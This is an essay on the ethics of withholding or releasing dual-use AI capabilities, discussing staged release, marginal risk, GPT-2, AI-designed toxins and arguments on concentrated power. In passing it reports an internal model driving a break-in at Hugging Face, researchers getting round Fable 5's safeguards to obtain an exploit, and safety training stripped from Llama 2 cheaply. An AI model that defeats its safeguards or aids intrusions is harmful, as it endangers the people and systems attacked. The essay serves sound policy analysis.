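# The Ethics of Withholding or Releasing Dangerous Capabilities

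## What it means to withhold or release a capability

Some technologies help many people but also enable a few to do serious harm. Whoever makes one has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and when. Nuclear physicists, biologists and computer-security researchers argued over such decisions long before large AI models existed. AI companies now face them with almost every major model.

An engineer who maintains a hospital's software can use a model that finds exploitable flaws to check the code, see where an intruder could get in, and close the gap. An extortionist can run the same model on the same code and get the same list of flaws. Finding flaws is a *capability*, meaning something a technology lets its user do, and this one is *dual-use*, meaning it serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Milder cases are common. Solaiman (2023) observes in *The Gradient of Generative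 AI Release* that a language model can correct grammar and translate, or write phishing messages and spam. The laboratory cannot simply remove the harmful use of the flaw-finding model, because both users want the same output, but it can choose who gets the model and on what conditions.

### The options, from closed to open

*Withholding* a capability means keeping it, for a time or for good, from people who could otherwise have had it. It comes in degrees. Solaiman sorts access to AI systems into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release means moving along this scale over time, and hosted access raises much the same moral questions as access through a programming interface. The scale covers only models that already exist, but a laboratory can also decline to build one.

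If the laboratory does not build the capability, nobody gains it from that laboratory, so there are no users to observe. The decision is easy to reverse because the laboratory can build the capability later, though another laboratory may build it first.

With *internal use*, only the company's own staff can use the model, and the company can log everything they do with it and shut it down. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, and at the far end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group inside the developer knows that the system exists. Internal use can still affect people outside the company. An OpenAI research model for internal use only was the main driver of a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to an OpenAI investigation described in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

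*Vetted access*, which companies often call "trusted access", opens the model to people or organisations that the laboratory has approved. The laboratory's control then depends on where the model runs. If it stays on the laboratory's computers, the laboratory knows who is using it, can log requests, and can close accounts. If approved users download a copy, the laboratory loses most of that control. Solaiman calls restrictions on downloads unreliable, because researchers share within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor whether someone lends a password or forwards the files. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

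*Hosted access* with safeguards opens the model to the public but keeps it on the provider's machines. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a provider adds to stop harmful use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a provider can still do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, cut off users, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and retire the model.

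In June 2026 one host, Anthropic, had to use several of these powers at once. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make its public model, Fable 5, identify software flaws and in one case supply an exploit, meaning a working method of attack. The US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and the models returned with a new filter, which by Anthropic's figures blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more innocent coding requests than before, because the capability is dual-use and a filter can seldom detect the purpose behind a request. Even after a worldwide suspension, users still know about any flaws the model has already found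 for them.

A developer that releases *open weights* gives up nearly all of these powers. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run, copy and modify the model. In principle the whole public gains the capability, but many people lack the hardware to use it. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. By default the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, although Kapoor and colleagues suggest that platforms which run open models for customers could help with monitoring. The developer can ask distributors to stop offering the files, but users can keep and share existing copies. Users can also remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

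A laboratory can make a model more open at any time, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Weights can also leak, so every option short of open weights depends on keeping the files secure. In 2022, Stability AI began by offering hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights afterwards. Solaiman reports that someone leaked them 12 days later.

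### A published fact and a working tool

Much of the older thinking about dangerous disclosure concerns knowledge. The usual term, "information hazard", comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a prepared physicist needs, and rivals who see such a bomb work learn that the effort will pay off. Bostrom adds that even drawing attention to published facts can raise the risk, because someone who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods, and public worry about one of them shortens the search.

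A working tool requires less skill from its recipient than a fact does. A pathogen's sequence is of little use to a person who cannot do the lab work, whereas a model that finds software flaws supplies much of the skill itself. The model also stays useful for longer than any flaw it finds. A published flaw loses most of its value to attackers once the software's owner repairs it and users install the repair, but attackers who have the model can use it to search other programs. Other entries in Bostrom's typology fit this case more closely than data and idea hazards do. One covers information systems that work exactly as specified and serve a harmful purpose by doing so. Another, which he calls development hazard, covers progress in a field that gives people stronger capabilities with bad consequences.

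In another respect, a tool is easier to control than published information. The host of a model can monitor how people use it and later withdraw access, which a publisher can't do with a sentence people have already read. Releasing the weights removes this advantage, because people can copy them as freely as they repeat a fact, and each copy includes the model's skill.

### Marginal risk and substitutes

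The *marginal risk* of releasing a capability is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Kapoor and colleagues, who write about open models, measure it as the increase in risk to society from intentional misuse, compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. If a free program already finds nine in ten of the flaws that a new model finds, the new model's marginal risk comes from the remaining tenth and from any gain in speed or ease. The added benefit is also smaller, since defenders have the free program too. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed work on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Many showed that a model could help with something harmful but did not measure how much it helped compared with the alternatives.

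The free program in this example is a *substitute*, another route to much the same capability. Commey lists the main ways substitutes arise: independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, releases by competitors or foreign laboratories, and distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. Commey counts a substitute as adequate only for a stated capability over a stated period. For example, a rival's model may match the original at finding flaws but be much worse at breaking into a network unaided.

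People also gain access to substitutes at different times. A state agency may be able to steal unreleased weights, which a volunteer who maintains free software is unlikely to try. The same release can therefore carry almost no marginal risk from governments but considerable marginal risk from casual criminals, so a single figure for a model's marginal risk can mislead.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

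These questions came into AI with GPT-2, a language model that now looks weak. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and the decision not to release it. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. On familiar topics it wrote reasonable text about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. The announcement also listed good uses, including writing assistants and better translation.

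OpenAI withheld the training data, training code and full weights of GPT-2, and published a technical paper and a model about a twelfth of the size. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but wanted to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to talk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

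Academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, recorded their complaints the next day that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but it objected to how OpenAI did so and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing up the hints.

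OpenAI first presented its plan for a *staged release*, in which progressively larger versions come out over time, in May. MIT Technology Review described the plan as a revision of OpenAI's stance, and in February the company had promised only to discuss the matter further in six months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and then the full 1.5 billion. In the meantime, four research institutions studied the models under agreement. Synced (2019) reported the last stage on 5 November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the February announcement.

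By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student in Munich dropped a plan to publish a replica after talking with researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Other developers had made larger language models public before the last stage of GPT-2's release.

When OpenAI released the final GPT-2 weights, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners had shown that misuse was possible. A centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned the model to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a survey by Cornell researchers, respondents rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model,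 reasoning from marginal risk before the term was common in AI.

The finding on misuse is weaker than it sounds. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but little skill and no working code. They attribute that talk to press coverage of the original announcement, which is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. They also say that states and sophisticated criminals would have been hard to detect. And the nine months of monitoring came before OpenAI released the weights of its largest model. The lack of observed misuse is equally consistent with a premature fear, a delay that worked, or misuse that nobody noticed.

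### The choice in late 2026

Laboratories now combine several of the options in one product. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations because it judged existing safeguards insufficient, and less than three months later it released a public model of the same class, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products built on one underlying model. Fable was for everyone, with risky requests diverted to a weaker model, and Mythos was for a small group of defenders, with some safeguards lifted. The current pair dates from November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the restricted version. Laboratories also hold stronger models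 that they have not released at all.

There are five positions on how a laboratory should choose between withholding and releasing a capability. Some people argue that withholding can be a duty, because a maker who knowingly hands out the means of grave harm shares the blame for it. Defenders of release by default put the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold a useful capability. A third group objects to delay because people die while a tool that could have helped them sits unused. Supporters of partial release would give the capability to defenders and vetted users first, and to the public later or with safeguards. Some critics think the real decision is whether to build the model, and that deciding at release is too late.

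Much of their disagreement is over five questions. Is withholding paternalistic, in that it limits people's choices for their own good without their consent? How much should precaution count when one option is irreversible? Does withholding change what happens if substitutes will soon be available? When does release, or secrecy, defeat its own purpose? And who is entitled to decide: the company that made the model, a government, or the people who would bear the harm?

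## The case that withholding can be a duty

Most people would think it wrong to sell a gun to a man who has just said he means to shoot his neighbour. The seller doesn't pull the trigger and may be sorry about the death, but he knew what the man wanted the gun for and could have refused at the cost of one sale. People who believe that a laboratory can have a duty to withhold a capability extend this judgement to makers who cannot name the person who will misuse it. Their argument has four premises:

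1. It is wrong to give people the means of grave harm when one can foresee that some of them will use it, unless there is a strong enough reason to do so.
2. A laboratory that releases a dangerous capability to everyone gives it to such people too.
3. The people they would harm have not agreed to bear the risk.
4. By withholding the capability, the laboratory can prevent much of the harm at a tolerable cost to itself and to innocent users.

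If all four are true, the laboratory ought to withhold the capability for as long as they stay true.

The exception in the first premise matters, because governments arm the police even though some officers will misuse their weapons. The third premise concerns consent. A patient who tries a risky drug accepts the danger in return for a possible cure, but patients whose hospital loses its computers to an extortionist never agreed to that risk. The point is weaker when the possible victims also benefit, since the same hospital may be safer because its engineer used the model before the extortionist did.

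### The dual-use dilemma

The philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007) begin *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* with an accident. Australian scientists trying to control plagues of mice altered a mild mousepox virus, hoping to make the mice infertile. The new strain instead killed mice, including vaccinated and naturally resistant ones. The result, published in 2001, suggested that a similar change might let smallpox overcome the human vaccine. The scientists meant well, and their dilemma arose from what other people might do with the work.

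Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and free inquiry are good in themselves as well as useful. They set this presumption against a project's danger, which they estimate by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by its severity. On this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as serious as the certain loss of a thousand lives. For this estimate, biologists can judge whether the work will produce something dangerous, security specialists whether anyone would turn it into a weapon, and public-health experts how many people would then fall ill. Miller and Selgelid conclude that scientists should presumably not do research that has a high probability of causing substantial loss of life. In less clear cases, they would weigh the danger against the benefits.

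They put little trust in the numbers. Arguably nobody could have predicted the mousepox result, and terrorists adapt to whatever defences they meet. They also concede that adding up future gains and losses may give too little weight to the rights of people alive now. Where possible, they would avoid the choice, for example by publishing findings in a form that lets only people with security clearance repeat the experiment. Miller and Selgelid's book of the same name (2008) adds that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harmful misuse is high.

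Miller and Selgelid also separate morality from law, since a government need not ban everything that is wrong. A laboratory could therefore have a duty to withhold a model even if no government should force it to.

### When a few people can destroy much

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the extreme case by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are grey because they need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

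Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they themselves would suffer greatly. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

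The argument holds even if there are very few such people. If each recipient of a capability has an independent probability *p* of using it for mass killing, the probability that at least one of *n* recipients will do so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of a mass killing is about one in 10,000 with a hundred recipients. With ten million recipients, the expected number of killers is about ten, and the chance that there are none is about one in 22,000. A laboratory that releases such a capability to the public can therefore be almost certain that someone will misuse it, even with no reason to suspect any particular user, so its position is closer to the gun seller's than it first appears.

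Bostrom also shows that a technology can be harder to use and still threaten civilisation if it does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. When the possible harm is worse, a lower probability of it should be enough to worry a maker.

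Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the solution. Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports withholding only up to a point. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard, who first discovers how to make the easy bomb, cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and others eventually work it out. Bostrom calls giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". He sees more use in narrow measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of everyone owning a machine to make it. Hosted access to an AI model works in much the same way.

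Few capabilities come near Bostrom's threshold. A model that finds software flaws could be used to shut down hospitals and cut off power without killing close to 15 per cent of humanity, so a duty to withhold it would have to rest on the ordinary principle that it is wrong to supply the means of grave harm.

### Who is responsible for the misuse?

The main objection is that the extortionist is responsible for the extortion, because he understood what he was doing and could have stopped. On an old view of causation, a free and informed decision to do harm starts a new chain of events, and supplying the tool is only a background condition. The laboratory did not want the crime either, and it sold the same model to millions of honest people. If it is guilty, so are carmakers whose cars are used in robberies. Society also already has police and regulators to deal with misuse. Robert Oppenheimer,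 who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it after you have succeeded.

The objection is right about the extortionist, but it assumes that blame comes in a fixed amount, so that blaming the laboratory reduces his share. A killer and the man who knowingly sold him the gun can each be fully to blame for the same death. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, points out that people already expect arms manufacturers to think about misuse before they choose their customers. They expect the same of companies whose cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs. Neither kind of company intends the misuse or is directly responsible for it. Douglas accepts that these facts may weaken the obligation, but denies that they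 remove it. However, the obligation he defends is only to assess how people are likely to use the work. It would require a laboratory to investigate before it releases a model, but doesn't settle what the laboratory should do with its findings.

Philosophers often approach harm that a person foresees but does not intend through the doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic moral theology. It permits such harm if the act is acceptable in itself, the person does not aim at the harm, the harm is not the means to the good, and the good is weighty enough to compensate. A laboratory that releases a flaw-finding model to help defenders easily meets the first three conditions, even if extortionists also use it, because the extortion is not what helps the defenders. The release must still meet the fourth, and the doctrine also requires the laboratory to look for a way to achieve the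 good without the harm. If the laboratory can supply the defenders without supplying the extortionists, general release is hard to justify.

The doctrine fits dual-use cases imperfectly because in its standard examples the harm is close to certain and follows directly from the act, while in dual-use cases it depends on someone else's choice. Plausibly, a person must answer for another's wrongdoing if she could reasonably foresee it and supplied the means or the opportunity. A bartender who keeps serving a customer holding car keys meets both conditions. Someone who refuses a kidnapper's demands may foresee that he will hurt the hostage, but she has not given him the means. Because the bartender supplied the means, he has a stronger obligation to prevent a crash than a passerby does. This supports the view that the laboratory has a duty to address misuse, perhaps by withholding the model or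 monitoring how people use it.

Under the US legal doctrine of *negligent entrustment*, a supplier can be liable for injuries if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use the item dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. A 2005 federal statute protects gun makers and sellers from most lawsuits over criminals' use of their products, but it still allows claims for negligent entrustment. So the user's free choice does not always release the supplier from liability. The doctrine would fit a company that watched a customer use its hosted model to attack a hospital and left the account open. But liability depends on what the supplier knew, or should have known, about the recipient. The doctrine therefore gives little support to withholding a model from the public because some unknown user will abuse it. Gun makers can be equally sure that some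 unknown buyer will commit a crime, and Congress still protected them from most lawsuits.

The remaining suggestion is that regulators should deal with misuse. Douglas takes it seriously as a *division of moral labour*. A defence lawyer fights for her client and relies on the court to reach a just verdict, and scientists might likewise pursue knowledge while expert bodies assess the risks. Such bodies could do this better and more efficiently than each scientist alone. But the arrangement fails if the experts don't do their part, and Douglas observed that research ethics committees generally had no instructions to consider misuse of the results. AI laboratories are in a somewhat different position today, since the US government did intervene over Fable 5. But it acted after the public had the model, so a laboratory cannot yet assume that somebody else has assessed its model before release.

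### Textbooks and encryption

The duty to withhold must have limits. If supplying the means of foreseeable harm were enough to create a duty, it would be wrong to publish a chemistry textbook or to release encryption software, which criminals use to hide their messages from the police. Almost nobody accepts these conclusions. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) states that institutions that take too little precaution become complicit in avoidable harm, while too much precaution leaves research constrained by fear. The article recommends a response in proportion to the risk.

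The four premises suggest that the strength of the response should depend on four factors. The harm has to be *severe*, since the principle covers only grave harm. It has to be *likely* enough for the maker to foresee, and the required likelihood falls as the severity rises. There must be few good *substitutes*, or withholding will prevent little. And the *burden on innocent users* has to be tolerable.

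These conditions combine into a rough test. Let *q* be the probability of a disaster if the laboratory releases the capability, and *r* the probability if it does not, which is above zero when substitutes exist. Let *D* be the harm from the disaster and *C* the loss to innocent users from withholding. Withholding does more good than harm when (*q* − *r*) × *D* is greater than *C*. Suppose release would raise the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, and withholding would lead to 50 deaths that defenders could have prevented. Release would add 200 expected deaths, so the laboratory should withhold. If a rival's model has already raised the risk to 2.8 per cent, release would add only 20 expected deaths, and withholding would do more harm than good.

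This sum counts a death that the laboratory enables and a death that it fails to prevent as equally bad. Someone who thinks it worse to enable a killing would withhold even if that led to somewhat more deaths overall, and much of the disagreement about the duty is over whether enabling a killing is worse. The sum also requires probabilities that a laboratory may be unable to estimate, and precautionary principles are meant for such cases.

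Encryption does not meet the conditions for withholding. Anyone with the skill can write an encryption program from published methods, and without encryption, banks could not safely take payments online and journalists could not protect their sources. Encryption can hide terrible crimes, but it does not itself give people the power to commit them.

### Three test cases

A chemistry textbook will describe some reactions with dangerous products, but there is no duty to withhold it. A reader who wanted to hurt people would still need materials, equipment and practice, and could learn the same chemistry from any other textbook. Withholding the book would also harm every student of the subject. Governments have long preferred to control materials rather than general knowledge, and *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* mentions old restrictions on making or possessing certain compounds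 and their ingredients. The textbook's author might still have a duty to leave out an unusually dangerous procedure if it is hard to find elsewhere and students can do without it.

The second case also comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, makes AI software that proposes new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to talk about misuse, which its scientists had never considered. To prepare, they had the software look for toxic molecules. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that it proposed 40,000 in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The team made none of them. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical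 Weapons*, the scientists wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and they decided not to narrow the list further. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were obliged to stop there.

The researchers published the finding but withheld the details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. The editor and reviewers then cut more. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the researchers published the finding to warn people in drug discovery, who do not normally think about misuse.

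The potential harm here is severe, but its likelihood is disputed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software but did not test whether the molecules were toxic. Substitutes also exist. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objects that the world has enough chemical weapons without AI, and Urbina and colleagues say that their own software resembles freely available programs.

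The conditions lead to different conclusions for different parts of the work. Hardly any honest user needs a list of probable poisons, so withholding it does almost no harm, and even a small risk is reason enough to do so. The drug-discovery software has great medical value and close substitutes, so the case for withholding it is weak. The paper proposed vetting its users and offering such models through a controlled interface. The general warning gave other companies a reason to protect their tools and gave criminals little practical help, though it may have drawn their attention to the idea. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, later asked in a talk whether the work should have been done at all.

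The case for withholding is stronger for an AI that finds exploitable flaws without human help than for either chemistry example. Attacks on hospitals or power networks can be severe, and they are likely because extortionists make money from them and the model does much of the skilled work. The duty to withhold weakens as rival models gain the same ability, because attackers can use those instead.

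Withholding a model also harms innocent users, including defenders who need it, so the verdict is not simple. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity comes directly from its general ability to understand and change complex software, so a company that withholds such a model entirely also deprives people of very good help with ordinary programming. The conditions therefore support letting defenders use the model while keeping it from the general public for a time, but not withholding it from everyone. The duty ends if the laboratory develops safeguards that reliably stop attackers, or if equally good substitutes become public.

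### Who holds the view about frontier AI

Anthropic took nearly this position in April 2026. In a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, the company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of that class safely, but first needed safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners and so had no access to the model, found the risks credible and called the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off.

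The statement gives a plan and a reason for it but does not claim that release would be morally wrong. Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It charged the selected organisations for access, and a reputation for dangerous power can be good publicity, as critics of OpenAI complained over GPT-2. Still, the company gave up sales to the general public in the meantime. If the duty to withhold is conditional, the public release of Fable 5 in June was permissible only if its safeguards were good enough, and the Amazon researchers soon found a way around them.

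## The case for release by default

Defenders of release by default hold that a laboratory should release a useful capability unless somebody can show that release would do serious harm. People who believe in a duty to withhold instead expect the laboratory to show that release is safe enough. Few defenders of release by default want every capability published, however harmful. They usually take release to mean open weights, because a host that can filter, monitor and cut off its users keeps much of the control they object to.

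Defenders of release by default appeal to liberty, the danger of concentrated power, and the value of outside scrutiny. These arguments are independent, so someone who gives liberty little weight may still think that outsiders will find faults the laboratory has missed.

### Liberty and the burden of proof

People in a free society do not normally have to explain why they want a tool. Anyone may buy a computer or a kitchen knife, and the law punishes the few who use one to hurt somebody. Withholding a capability takes something from every honest user because of what a few strangers might do. Defenders of release think whoever withholds it owes those users a reason backed by evidence. An imaginable harm isn't enough, since people can imagine one for almost anything.

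Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, applied this reasoning to a proposal that governments license the development of the most capable models. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A model's developer could guarantee this only by letting nobody use the model directly. Howard argued that a model only calculates numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so governments should regulate use rather than development. The person who does harm would be liable, but the toolmaker generally would not be unless it was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. He also thought governments should follow the doctor's maxim to first do no harm, because bad rules can last for decades once somebody profits from them.

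Howard directed his argument at the state, and it is weaker against a company that keeps its own model to itself. Such a company doesn't forbid anyone from doing anything, just as a novelist who leaves a manuscript in a drawer doesn't censor her readers. A defender of release could answer that some capabilities matter so much, and come from so few makers, that refusing to supply them has the effect of a ban. That answer is plausible, but it depends on how much power the makers have, so an appeal to liberty alone does not show that a laboratory must publish.

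The best reply to Howard is that liability comes after the harm. It deters people who expect to be caught and compensates victims who survive, but an extortionist who runs open weights on his own machine in another country has little to fear from it. Wide distribution also gives more attackers access, and with enough recipients some misuse is close to certain.

Howard's answer was to protect the targets. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, governments should secure the printers. He admitted this would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers. This works best where an attacker needs one of a limited number of machines. Flawed software runs almost everywhere and takes much longer to secure. Howard also assumed that "we have time", and cited two other writers who forecast a less than 1 per cent chance of transformative AI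 by 2043. Progress since then has made that forecast hard to rely on, so there may be little time to build the defences he proposed.

### Concentrated power

The staff of an AI company can remove a model's filters, retrain it and study its internal workings, but members of the public who use it through a filtered service cannot. Howard argued that this gap would widen, because people with full access can use one model to build the next. Howard also argued that restriction would not keep the capability from everyone dangerous. Weights are easy to copy, so people who want power would steal them, bribe somebody for them, or infiltrate the companies that hold them. Ordinary people would then have only the filtered service to protect themselves against large companies, governments and thieves with the full model.

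Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI with railways and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who accumulated power. He grants that many leaders of AI laboratories are thoughtful, but argues that their good intentions are not a system of government. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on.

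An episode in June 2026 gave these worries some support. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, recounts that Fable 5 at first notified users whenever it passed a risky request to a weaker model, unless they seemed to be using its answers to train another model. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made these diversions visible too. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

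Governments can also abuse control over access. The Stimson Center notes that the US government's sudden interest in reviewing models followed a public clash with Anthropic over military use of its AI, and worries that officials could use such reviews to discipline companies as well as to protect the public. A blogger's essay, *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, adds that a government that can delay a release can also press for changes in how the model describes the world. According to the essay, only open models with an open training process could prove that nobody had made such changes. Neither piece shows that officials have misused these powers, but the possibility is enough for people who want to prevent concentrated power before anyone abuses it.

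Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, reply that open weights spread less power than they appear to. They distinguish four things that people might want to share: the development of AI, its use, its profits, and decisions about how society governs it. Open release does most to share development, since outsiders can modify the model, but only a few organisations have the computing power, data and skilled staff to build the next leading model. The original developer can also add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Open release does least to share governance, because the general public still has hardly any say over what companies build, and the decision to publish is usually made by one company.

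A foreword to the United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a model can carry an open licence and still be out of reach for most people, because others hold the data, computers and expertise needed to run it.

As alternatives to open release, Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards, and a "golden share", a single share that can outvote all the others and that a representative public committee could control. These would address governance more directly than releasing weights does, but they depend on companies or legislatures to set them up and keep them going. Nobody can take back published weights, which makes open release dangerous but also makes it a dependable way to share power.

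Another difficulty for the argument is that open release can also give criminals unaccountable power. A criminal group that can use a model to shut down a hospital has power over the patients without their consent and answers to nobody. Someone who fears the laboratory's unaccountable power has reason to fear this too. Open release is attractive on these grounds only if it helps the public resist powerful institutions more than it helps criminals prey on the public.

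### Outside scrutiny

The argument that openness allows scrutiny is older than computing. In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described the sharing of results as one of the norms that make science work, and secrecy as its opposite. Another norm was what he called organised scepticism, the habit of testing every claim regardless of who makes it. Scientists can do this only if they have access to the work being tested.

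The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a different reason in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They make little progress if each person works alone on a share of the pieces, but if they work in sight of one another, everyone can see what becomes possible each time someone fits a piece. Nobody could plan the work centrally, because nobody knows in advance who will see the next step.

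Both reasons apply to AI models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that outside investigators of digital technology, including members of the groups it harmed most, have repeatedly found problems that developers missed. Some research also needs the weights. Scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the company retires it, and a provider's safeguards can block legitimate work, such as simulating online behavior that includes abuse. With open weights, people can adapt a model to languages its maker neglected, or run it inside a hospital without sending patients' records elsewhere.

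Much of this scrutiny may require only that researchers have access. Seger and colleagues match the kind of access to the kind of research:

- To measure what a model can do, researchers can often just send it questions and study the answers.
- To study how training changes its behaviour, they need to retrain it, which a company can allow through a controlled interface.
- To work out how it produces its answers, they need full or nearly full access to its internals.

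A laboratory could supply all of these to vetted outsiders. It could also release a model in stages, or pay members of the public who report failures. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. The Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June did not need its weights either.

Seger and colleagues acknowledge that these substitutes have faults. A laboratory that picks its own auditors and sets the terms of access can choose friendly auditors and steer researchers away from awkward questions. Outsiders may not know what to ask for. When OpenAI tried paying the public for reports of failures in ChatGPT, it received over 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed. Seger and colleagues would therefore have an independent body decide who gets access, and would make audits compulsory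 for potentially dangerous models.

Critics of open release also doubt that AI gains as much from openness as ordinary software does. When a volunteer finds a flaw in a web browser, the developer can usually fix it, and users want the fix. Openness also helps people find flaws in AI models, but these are harder to locate and fix. A safety update often removes something the model could do before, so if the weights are open, a person who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old copy.

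Controlled access therefore works fairly well for finding faults, provided that the laboratory does not choose its own critics. It does less to help people discover new uses. An auditor can look for known kinds of danger, but nobody can select in advance the nurse or farmer who will think of a use the maker never considered. Polanyi's argument is strongest on this point, and Seger and colleagues agree that open release helps most with finding new applications.

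### Does restriction weaken security?

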